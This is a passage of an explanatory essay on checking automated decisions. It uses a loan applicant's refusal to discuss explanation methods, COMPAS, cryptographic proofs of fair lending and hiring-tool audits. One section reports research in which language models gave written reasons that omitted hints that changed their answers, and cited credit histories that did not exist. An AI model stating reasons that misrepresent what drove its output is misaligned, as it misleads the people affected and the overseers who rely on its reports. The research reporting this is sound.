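This leaves open whether the methods work on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that use only a small neighbourhood around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data,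 but not on images.

Other results are more favourable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP correctly identified the most important inputs in most cases, though neither was entirely reliable about the direction of each input's effect. An applicant may therefore learn that her debt mattered but not whether owing less would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries can test whether changing any of ten inputs by 5% changes the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Two queries are enough to find out only whether one more year at her address would have got Ana the loan.

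### When the explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 American data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

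Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two sources, one of which is interaction between inputs. Suppose a model adds 6 points for applicants who have both a permanent job and savings, and nothing for those with only one. When an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither, SHAP splits the bonus equally, giving 3 points to each input. A method that measures how many points the applicant would lose without savings gives savings the full 6.

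The other source is correlation between inputs. If older applicants have usually lived at their addresses for longer, some methods credit age with part of the effect of years at the address, and others don't.

Agreement between methods is some evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one of them. On German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP showed similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account, but did not always agree on the direction or size of an effect.

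Thackshanaramana held the method fixed and instead made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 data sets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, SHAP ranked the inputs in substantially different orders. The rankings mostly agreed for models of the same type, such as two sets of decision trees, but often differed between trees and weighted sums.

SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the background data, so they don't reveal how the model reasons internally. Two models with identical outputs for every possible input get identical values. The models in the study gave the same yes-or-no predictions on the available data, but their underlying scores and their predictions on other inputs could differ. Even so, if a lender chooses between two models that would make the same decisions about its current applicants, its choice could change the reasons it gives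 them.

A lender can also manipulate these methods. LIME changes inputs independently and KernelSHAP combines one person's data with another's, so both create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at one address. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this can be exploited to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. The model applies a biased rule to realistic applicants and a harmless one to unrealistic applicants. An evaluator who submits only realistic applications is harder to fool in this way.

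### What would overturn a refusal

An accurate explanation can still be no help to someone who thinks a decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense, assuming for the sake of argument that common sense is right.

Suppose everyone agrees that it should make no difference whether Ana has lived at her address for four years or five. The lender refuses her application with four years and approves it with five, so one of those decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Likewise, if a higher income should always help and LIME gives income a negative weight near Ana, then the model is inaccurate for someone similar to her, though perhaps not for her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called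 Anchors can show at most that there is an error somewhere nearby. Most models have such errors, so finding one is weak evidence for reversing a particular decision.

They propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The simplest is a wrong input, such as the extra zero in Ana's debt. She needs to see the data the lender used and be able to submit a corrected version to check whether the decision changes.

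The second comes from other models that the lender could equally well have used. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the lender varies these choices to train 100 equally good models, and 70 refuse Ana while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model from this process had at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her. An outsider can't get this figure by querying the one model in use, because calculating it requires the training data and the training process.

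The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never used. Ana might have proof that she repaid a much larger loan in another country. The lender's formula has no input for such proof, so no test of the formula would reveal it.

Lawyers have also been sceptical of the standard methods. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to assess technical explanations of automated decisions under the GDPR. The scholars found problems with how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how far they helped people exercise their rights. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the law.

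### COMPAS: the same records, different conclusions

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, shows how much people can disagree even when they have the same records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. It found the tool biased against Black defendants, a finding that many later works cite, including *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020).

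Among people who had no new arrest, ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, looked instead at people with medium or high scores. Of these, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a given score meant roughly the same for both groups.

Both sets of figures are correct. An invented example shows how they fit together:

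| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| People with a high score | 50 | 20 |
| High score and a new arrest | 30 | 12 |
| New arrests among people with a high score | 60% | 60% |
| High scores among people with no new arrest | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

By Northpointe's measure the tool treats the groups equally, and by ProPublica's it treats group A much worse. In general, the share of people with no new arrest who nevertheless have a high score equals

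[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

where p is the group's rate of new arrests, v is the share of high scores that a new arrest follows, and s is the share of people with a new arrest who had a high score. If v and s are the same for two groups but p is higher for one, that group must have more false alarms, unless the predictions are perfect. More records would not settle which measure a court should care about.

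The two sides could have had this disagreement even with full access to the code. Access would have helped with their second disagreement, which was about what caused the scores. ProPublica fitted a formula to the records to see whether race was still associated with higher scores after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants.

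Rudin objects that ProPublica's formula was too simple. COMPAS appears to depend on age in a more complicated way than the formula allowed for, and age is related to race in the data. Suppose a tool gives 18-year-olds much higher scores than 24-year-olds, but the analyst puts everyone under 25 in one category. If the Black defendants in that category are younger on average, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race. Rudin concludes only that COMPAS might not depend on race beyond race's connection with age and criminal history.

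The outside researchers could have distinguished these possibilities if they had been able to run COMPAS on inputs they chose, such as the same criminal history at every age from 18 to 25, but they only had data from observed cases. Even a clear answer would not have refuted the first complaint, because a tool that never receives a person's race can still produce more false alarms for one group.

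### Reasons written by a language model

A language model that assesses loan applications can also give reasons for its decisions in plain English, and a lender might pass these on to Ana as the explanation. But the reasons are another output of the same model, which can produce a convincing paragraph about her debt whether or not her debt affected the decision. In an extreme case, the language models in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage tests cited credit histories that the applications didn't contain.

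A paired test can measure how often stated reasons leave out something that affected the output. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought a certain answer was correct. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one hinted at, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

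The figures are not estimates for a lender's model in 2026, because the tests involved exam questions and much stronger models have since replaced both models tested. An evaluator could still apply the method to a set of mortgage applications by changing only the neighbourhood, finding the applications where the decision changed, and counting how many of the stated reasons mention the neighbourhood.

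It is harder to confirm that a stated reason is true. If a model's output gives Ana's debt as the reason for refusing her application, the evaluator can resubmit the application with no debt. An approval would show that the debt made a difference, but not that it was the only thing that did. A refusal would not prove the stated reason false, because a second, unstated reason might have been sufficient on its own.

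### The purpose behind a rule

Suppose two lenders use Ana's formula. The first included years at an address because it found in its records that people who move less often are more likely to repay. At the second, a manager proposed the same input to keep out recent immigrants. Any given applicant gets the same score from both lenders, so the counterfactuals, LIME weights and SHAP values are the same too. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the different reasons either, because both programs contain the same line.

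Kroll and colleagues ask how anyone can "judge the intent of a piece of software". In this case the intent belongs to the people who chose the input. Busuioc describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others who can question and judge it. She holds the people who build and use public bodies' algorithms responsible for them. Evidence of why people chose an input has to come from outside the model, such as the manager's emails, minutes of the meeting where the lender adopted the formula, or the alternatives the lender tested and rejected.

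The same three changes would get Ana a loan from either lender, so the purpose makes no difference to her next application. It matters if she wants to challenge the rule itself, because the manager's email could support a claim of discrimination that the formula alone might not.

A court may need to know why a practice was adopted to decide what kind of discrimination it involves. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the CJEU considered an electricity company that had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but less than two metres above the ground elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which is lawful if the company has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to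 pursue it. The height of the meters would be the same in either case. The court told the national judges to consider other evidence, including the company's statements that Roma were mainly responsible for tampering with meters.

If most recent immigrants in the lenders' area share an ethnic origin, the same reasoning could apply to them. The second lender would then risk a finding of direct discrimination, while the first could still try to justify its rule with its repayment records.

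A regulator can measure the approval gap without knowing why either lender chose the input, and can order both to drop it. Purpose matters when the regulator sets a penalty. The GDPR, for instance, lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors that determine a fine. Purpose also affects how closely the regulator should watch each lender afterwards. The first lender would probably look for another input that predicts repayment, whereas the second might look for another proxy for being an immigrant.

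## Systems designed to prove how they decided

Neither publishing the formula on Ana's refusal letter nor testing the lender's system can establish whether the lender used that formula to refuse her, because it may have run a different one that day. Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations produce evidence as they make each decision, so that someone can check it afterwards. An organisation has to design its system to do this from the start, because nobody can recover evidence that the system never recorded.

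### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They relate it to the American constitutional principle of due process, which requires rules to be general instead of made for individual cases. It has four parts:

- The organisation uses the same rule for every decision.
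- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom it will decide about.
- The rule and a person's inputs are enough to reproduce that person's decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controls any random choices.

Using the same rule for everyone prevents a manager from waiving the threshold for a friend. Fixing the rule in advance stops the lender from reading Ana's application and then adjusting the formula so that she fails. The formula wouldn't have to name her, since postcode, sex and month of birth can be enough to single someone out. If decisions are reproducible, a court can rerun her application and get the same 7. If nobody controls the random choices, a manager can't repeat a draw until Ana's name comes up.

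The lender can keep its rule secret, but it has to announce that it has chosen a fixed rule and then prove that it follows that rule. Kroll and colleagues describe four tools for this.

### Software verification

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has an invariant, instead of running the program on examples. Suppose Ana's lender wants to prove that an applicant's street never affects the decision. It considers any two applications that differ only in the street, and goes through the program line by line:

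1. The first line calculates a score from income, debt and years at the address. These are the same in both applications, so the scores are the same.
2. The second line compares the score with 10. Equal scores give equal results.
3. The program has no other lines, so both applicants get the same decision.

The proof covers all 51 million possible applications without running any of them. If someone had added a line of code that refuses everybody on one street, the proof would fail at that line, because the line reads the applicant's street.

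Real programs are too long to check this way by hand, so programmers use software. They can write a program and its proof together in a tool such as Coq, which checks every step of the proof. A model checker instead searches systematically for an input that breaks the invariant. When Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2017, verifying a whole program was expensive work for specialists. But researchers had verified the core of an operating system, and Airbus used such methods on aircraft software.

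The lender also has to convince other people. It can attach the proof to the program so that anyone who receives them can check the proof by computer. Alternatively, a body that people trust can check the proof and sign that exact version of the program.

### Cryptographic commitments

A proof about a program is of little use to Ana if the lender ran a different program on her application. A cryptographic commitment ties the lender to one version, as if it had left the program with a notary in a sealed envelope. The lender runs the program file and a random key through a mathematical function that returns a short code, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the program from the code, and the lender can't find a different program that produces it. If a court later asks for the program, the lender hands over the file and the key, and the court repeats the calculation to check that it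 gets the same code.

Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the code in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, so that there is a record of when it was published. If the code appeared in January and Ana applied in March, the lender can't have written the rule in response to her application.

In many American jurisdictions, officials may use only certified voting software in polling places. Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions anyway to get extra features or bug fixes. With a commitment to the certified version, an inspector could have checked whether the machines were running it.

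The lender can still commit to meaningless data, or refuse to reveal the data it committed to. The court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Courts can assume the worst, as they sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. It would be better to make the lender prove, at the time of the decision, that the data is genuine.

### A zero-knowledge proof of Ana's refusal

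A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Two millionaires could use one to find out which of them is richer, and should pay for lunch, without either disclosing her wealth. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the lender would:

1. publish a commitment to its program before it takes any applications
2. publish a commitment to Ana's inputs
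3. publish a commitment to its decision
4. publish a proof that the committed program, run on the committed inputs, gives the committed decision.

Anyone can check this proof without learning the rule, Ana's debts or whether she got the loan. Ana can also check that her proof refers to the same program as everybody else's. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing the numbers, but a small version of Ana's case shows how it can work. Suppose everyone knows that the lender multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the results, but the weights are secret. For each weight, the lender picks a secret random number, calculates

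2^weight × 3^(random number)

and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23:

| | Secret weight | Secret random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Debt | −2 | 7 | 12 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 3 |

(The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the lender can use 2⁹ in place of 2⁻².)

Ana raises each commitment to the power of her own input, 3, 2 or 2, and multiplies the results. She gets 4³ × 12² × 3² = 82,944, which leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so this 6 is a commitment to her score, even though she hasn't seen the weights. The lender then sends her the score, 7, and the matching sum of its random numbers, 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 36. She calculates 2⁷ × 3³⁶, which also leaves a remainder of 6, so her score under the committed weights is 7.

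With a number as small as 23, the lender could easily find a false score that passes the check. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

This version reveals Ana's score, and three applicants who compared their scores could usually work out all three weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would also hide the 7 and prove only that it is below 10. If scores are whole numbers, the lender can commit to the binary digits of 9 minus the score, here 9 − 7 = 2, then prove that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. A score of 10 or more would make the difference negative, so no such digits would exist.

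Even a perfect proof doesn't hide what can be inferred from the decisions, so an evaluator who can submit applications could still recover this formula from about thirty yes-or-no answers.

### Fair random choices

The lender randomly selects one application in a hundred for extra checks. It can make this draw reproducible by calculating every random choice from one recorded starting number, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same results, so a court can rerun the draw. However, the lender must not be able to choose the seed.

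One way is to combine numbers from several sources. The lender commits to a secret number, say 61. Ana writes 48 on her application, and a public draw produces 27. The total is 136, and the lender checks only applications whose total ends in 00, so it doesn't check Ana's. If at least one of the three numbers is random, and nobody could adjust the others after seeing it, the last two digits of the total are random too. The lender has to commit first because otherwise it could see the 48 and the 27, then choose 25 to make the total 100.

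A lender that uses one seed for many applications could also reorder them until Ana's application got the unlucky number. Kroll and colleagues therefore include something the lender can't change, such as her social security number.

They recommend mixing several sources of randomness because people may distrust any one of them. The American standards agency NIST publishes random numbers, but it also standardised a random number generator that very likely contained a National Security Agency back door. In another case, an employee of an association of state lotteries installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets.

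### Redesigning the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the diversity visa lottery, which in 2017 gave 50,000 people a year the right to live permanently in the United States. The State Department sorted applicants into six regions by country of birth and put each region's applicants in random order. A formula based on recent immigration determined how many people to accept from each region. The department selected that many from the top of each list and checked whether they were eligible.

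Some applicants suspected that the government favoured particular people. This suspicion could endanger winners, because others might take a visa as evidence that the winner had secretly worked with the United States. The department had also initially announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the program would not have removed the suspicion. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get different winners. The department couldn't publish the applications either, since many people don't want others to know they applied. It could have published a number for each applicant instead of a name, but then officials could have waited for the draw and given a winning number to someone they favoured.

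In the new design, the department would:

1. publish a commitment to its program in the Federal Register long before the draw
2. publish a commitment to all the application data
3. create the seed from its own committed number, numbers drawn at a public ceremony or supplied by independent organisations, and a number calculated from each application
4. publish a proof that the committed program and data produce the announced results.

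An oversight body would separately check that the program follows the statute. Losing applicants would know that the department used the same program for everyone and did not rerun the draw to get a result it preferred. Winners could show that they won by chance.

Officials could still add fake applicants and, if one won, give the visa to anyone they chose. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to prove nobody did this, though they point to methods from electronic voting that could help.

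### A regular procedure can still be wrong

The visa lottery suits these tools because Congress had already decided the rule in public, whereas Ana's lender wrote its own. If the program the lender committed to refuses everyone on a certain street, the lender still meets all four conditions. It fixed the rule in advance and applies it to everybody, and a court can reproduce each decision.

An authority can also ask for proof that the street never affects the decision. The lender could similarly prove that no applicant's result would change if her sex were different. But someone has to think of the property to prove, just as an evaluator has to think of testing streets. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

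The specification can also be wrong. If it counts only complete years, a program verified against it will give 4 points to someone who has lived at an address for four years and eleven months. Laws are often too vague to serve as specifications. Legislators may leave a term open because they can't agree on a definition or can't foresee every case, and courts then settle the details as disputes arise. But a programmer has to settle them before the program can run, and that choice applies to everyone. Kroll and colleagues propose that lawmakers state which properties a program must have, leave courts free to review the results, and set dates by which someone must reconsider the program.

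A proof can be valid even when the inputs are false. If a clerk typed an extra zero in Ana's debt, the lender will commit to the wrong figure, and the proof will still be valid. She can catch the mistake only if the lender shows her the inputs it committed to.

The proof also doesn't give Ana a reason for her refusal. It shows only that the lender followed its rule, whatever that was. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) combine the proof with an explanation. They point out that a bank would rather give a refused applicant an explanation she can't contest. It could run LIME on a different model from the one that refused her, or pick settings that make the result look harmless. In their system, the bank first commits to its model. The bank and the applicant then each supply a random number, and a program uses both to generate the made-up applications that LIME needs. The bank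 proves that it calculated the weights in the explanation correctly from the committed model. For the neural networks they tested with standard LIME, the proof took at most a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check.

One of Yadav and colleagues' variants avoids all-zero weights by finding a nearby application that gets the opposite decision and explaining the model there. Ana would then know that the bank had run LIME honestly, but LIME's weights could still mislead her in the ways described earlier.

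### Proving that a model is fair

Since 2023, researchers have developed zero-knowledge proofs about how fairly a secret model treats people. Confidential-PROFITT (2023) proves that an organisation trained its decision trees with a particular method for making them fairer. In *OATH* (2024), Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi object that such a proof covers only the training, and that a model that is fair on its training data may not be fair to the people who apply. *FairProof* (2024) deals with individual decisions, proving that a neural network treats similar people similarly. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), the time FairProof takes to produce a proof grows exponentially with the number of units in the network.

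Franzese and colleagues' own system checks the approval gap among real applicants:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap on a test data set is within a limit.
2. Whenever someone applies, the auditor receives a commitment to the application and the answer.
3. Later, the lender proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is within the limit.
4. The auditor draws a random sample of records from each group. For each one, the lender proves that its model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the earlier commitment.

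To make the gap look smaller by ε, the lender has to falsify at least a fraction ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 records from each group, a lender that hides 1 percentage point has about a 1 in 190 million chance of escaping detection. If it hides a quarter of a point, the chance is still below 1%. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions, and each applicant waits only about a quarter of a second longer.

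This partly answers Kim's objection that the causes of discrimination often lie outside the code, because the proof covers what happened to the people who applied. The proof doesn't show whether the lender can justify the gap.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does not use individual records. It uses the model's weights and general statistics about the two groups, which could come from a census, to calculate a limit on the gap. Suppose citizens and recent immigrants have the same average income and debt, but citizens have lived at their addresses for four years longer on average. Under Ana's lender's formula, citizens score 1 × 4 = 4 points more on average. The lender could prove that this difference is below some limit without revealing the weight. The result holds for any applicants who fit the statistics, but for a neural network the limit can be well above the actual gap. *Certified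 but Private* describes limits of this kind as weak compared with those for individual cases.

The three systems prove different things on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable:

| | What the organisation proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | Similar people get similar treatment | 130 | About 4 minutes per applicant |
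| Franzese and colleagues | The gap in real decisions is within a limit | 42.5 million | About 10 seconds per decision on average (estimated) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A calculated bound on the gap is within a limit | 47 million | 343 seconds in total |

### A test on mortgage applications

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried out a proof that an American bank might give its supervisor. They trained a simple four-input model on real mortgage applications and used it to decide 32,768 others. In a real audit, the supervisor would issue a random number to determine the sample, so that the bank couldn't choose flattering cases. The researchers used a fixed number instead.

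They split the sample into 32 batches. Each proof took about 4 seconds to produce, and checking all 32 took less than 2 seconds. The proved gap between white and nonwhite applicants was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the full set of 102,477 applications the sample came from. They also trained a second version of the model and confirmed that a proof for the first did not pass as a proof for the second.

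The proof could not finish for one batch because it contained an application with an absurd ratio of loan to property value, probably a placeholder code that had survived the data cleaning. The gap in the full set had been 9.1 points before the researchers capped extreme values and refitted the model. They made the caps a fixed, published rule because a bank that could remove applications by hand could also choose its result. This error happened to stop the proof, but a more plausible wrong number would not have.

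The sample matters as much as the cryptography. An early attempt used 64 applications, only 12 of them from nonwhite applicants, and the gap in that sample was far from the true one. A valid proof can also be weak evidence of how later applicants will be treated if the organisation knew the test cases in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine schemes for certifying models at least partly failed to guarantee how a model would behave after the audit. They recommend fresh test data independent of the model and its training.

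A bank could instead run its calculations inside a secure chip that certifies which program it ran. Uddin and colleagues accept that this is faster and simpler. But the supervisor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into such chips.

### Larger models and proofs of training

If a lender built its model with machine learning, Ana may also want to know where the model's rule came from. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) lets an organisation prove that it trained a model on a committed data set using XGBoost, a method popular in finance that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ZKBoost would expose a lender that edited the finished trees by hand to exclude a street. The proof checks the finished trees instead of repeating the training, so it takes much less computation. The team, which includes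 JPMorgan researchers, tested ZKBoost on credit default data and other standard data sets.

Proofs for language models take far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *zkComposer* (2026) also describes proving a result as taking substantially more computation than producing it. Proofs of training have also become faster. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof about a language model's training took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check, although the tests used artificial data.

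Researchers ran all these fairness and lending proofs on test data, not on a lender's live decisions. Commercial products are also scarce. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs as a product. It attributes this to the cost for the largest models, which doesn't explain why a lender with a three-input formula would do without them.

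### Who would adopt them

A lender may not want anyone to check its model. Franzese and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to build models that outsiders can't audit, partly because evidence of unfairness damages their reputation. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note that cryptographic proofs usually need the provider's active cooperation, and propose audits that hide which cases count.

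Kroll and colleagues reply that the law can give organisations a reason to use these tools. It could require them to do so, or let them choose between using the tools and disclosing their code and inputs, at least to courts. A lender that valued its trade secrets would then have reason to choose the tools. Courts would also have to accept the proofs as evidence, which may take time. American courts took years to accept DNA testing. Kroll and colleagues also mention concerns that judges now trust some DNA methods too much. A judge could likewise put too much trust in a valid proof about an unjust rule.

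The choice between proof and disclosure would be less of an incentive in the EU because, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must already submit the protected information to the authority or court. An authority that has the formula and Ana's inputs can recalculate her score without a zero-knowledge proof. It still needs to know that the lender hasn't changed the formula since refusing her, and a dated commitment, which takes almost no computation, would establish that. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to Ana, because she may have no right to see the formula.

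## Review by the organisation that decides

In an internal review, the organisation that makes the decisions, or an auditor it hires, checks how they are made. A lender can examine its own formula without cryptography because its staff can read the weights, look up the repayment records behind them and ask the manager who proposed counting years at an address.

The organisation can also act before anyone suffers harm. Outsiders can usually measure an approval gap only once the lender has started refusing people, but the lender can test a formula on past applications beforehand. If it leaves out years at an address and finds that the shorter formula predicts repayment almost as well, it can drop that input, and recent immigrants will not be refused loans because of it. Only someone with the repayment records can make this comparison.

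### Katyal's human impact statement

In her 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal argues that much of the effort to prevent algorithmic discrimination has to come from companies. American legislators seemed unwilling to act, companies knew far more about their models than anyone else did, and many people never find out that a model has discriminated against them. Katyal concedes that government intervention would work much better, but sees little prospect of it.

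She proposes a "human impact statement", based on the reports that environmental law requires for some large projects. Before using a model, a company would identify the groups it might affect and study whether its errors or decisions would harm some of them more than others. The company would then compare the model in detail with less discriminatory alternatives and explain its choice. Once the model was in use, the company would examine it and its training data again. People other than the programmers would be responsible for the statement.

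For Ana's lender, this would mean writing down why it counts years at an address and what else it considered.

But a company can write such a statement and carry on as before. Katyal describes two American precedents. Environmental impact statements can oblige an authority to act on their findings, while the racial impact statements that some states prepare on proposed criminal laws only inform legislators. She also worries that self-interest will shape what a company writes about itself, so she considers how the law could protect employees who speak out.

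Her premise about legislators is dated, since the EU and New York City have passed laws on automated decisions. But those laws leave much of the checking to companies and the auditors they pay, so her worry about self-interest still applies.

### An audit before launch

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Auditors inside the company follow a system through five stages before launch:

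1. **Scoping.** They ask what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for which part and interview them.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather descriptions of the training data and of how well the model performs for different groups.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's declared principles and draw up a plan for dealing with the risks.

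In the internal audits that Raji and colleagues describe, only the testing could work from inputs and outputs alone. They borrowed ideas from industries such as medical devices, where manufacturers keep a file on how they designed each product. They meant internal audits to complement outside scrutiny, not replace it.

Some later proposals keep this breadth. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for auditing hiring tools that cover a company's governance and risk assessment as well as its statistics on different groups. Others look more closely at individual results. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that the standard free software for fairness testing works mainly at group level. It proposes a tool that runs alongside an employer's applicant software and audits each decision.

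### When the deployer sees only outputs

The argument for internal review depends on the organisation being able to look inside its model. An employer that buys a screening tool often can't. It sends in applications and gets back scores or recommendations, much as an outside evaluator would, and the vendor may treat everything else as a trade secret.

In that case, neither company knows enough. The vendor has the weights but may not know each employer's threshold or how well its hires did the job. The employer knows both but not the weights. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, an economist who has studied such tools, says the legal risk nevertheless "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor".

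An employer could still learn a lot about a system by running queries of its own choosing, but it may do only what the law requires, which can be a table of group statistics.

### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must carry out the audit, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

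For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The approval gap is 10 percentage points. If the rates were 12% and 2%, the gap would still be 10 points, but the ratio would fall to 0.17.

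American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it may well be breaking discrimination law.

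For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose five of ten men score 90, five of ten women score 60, and the other ten people score 20. The median is 40, half of each group is above it, and the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 80, it will interview five men and no women.

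The audit also does not show why a ratio is low. One tool might mark down graduates of women's colleges, while another might give credit for a licence that the job requires and that fewer of the women who applied hold. Both could produce a ratio of 0.8. The law does not require the auditor to find out which inputs matter, and Cen and Alur note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the model and interpret the evidence. The required categories are sex and race or ethnicity, so an audit can comply without examining age or disability.

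### Pooled jobs and missing applicants

An auditor may combine records from different jobs and even different employers. This can hide discrimination completely, as in the following invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 advance | 30 of 100 advance | 0.6 |
| Finance jobs | 30 of 100 advance | 50 of 100 advance | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 advance | 80 of 200 advance | 1.0 |

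*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found roughly this pattern in 4 million real applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's tool. The totals looked balanced, but at some individual positions the ratios for Black and Asian applicants were below four-fifths. According to Dunham, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for such positions. Grouping the positions by occupation hid almost all of these disparities.

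Those figures cover only people who stated their race, and 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the study. New York's audits have the same difficulty, because the rules forbid auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much the missing people could matter. If all the applicants with unknown details belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would lie between

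selected / (applicants + unknown) and (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In the example with 150 women, suppose another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 60/180, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If all 30 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 90/180, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1. The published ratio of 0.8 is compatible with both cases.

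Gerchick and colleagues applied this to real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants won't all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

### What employers published

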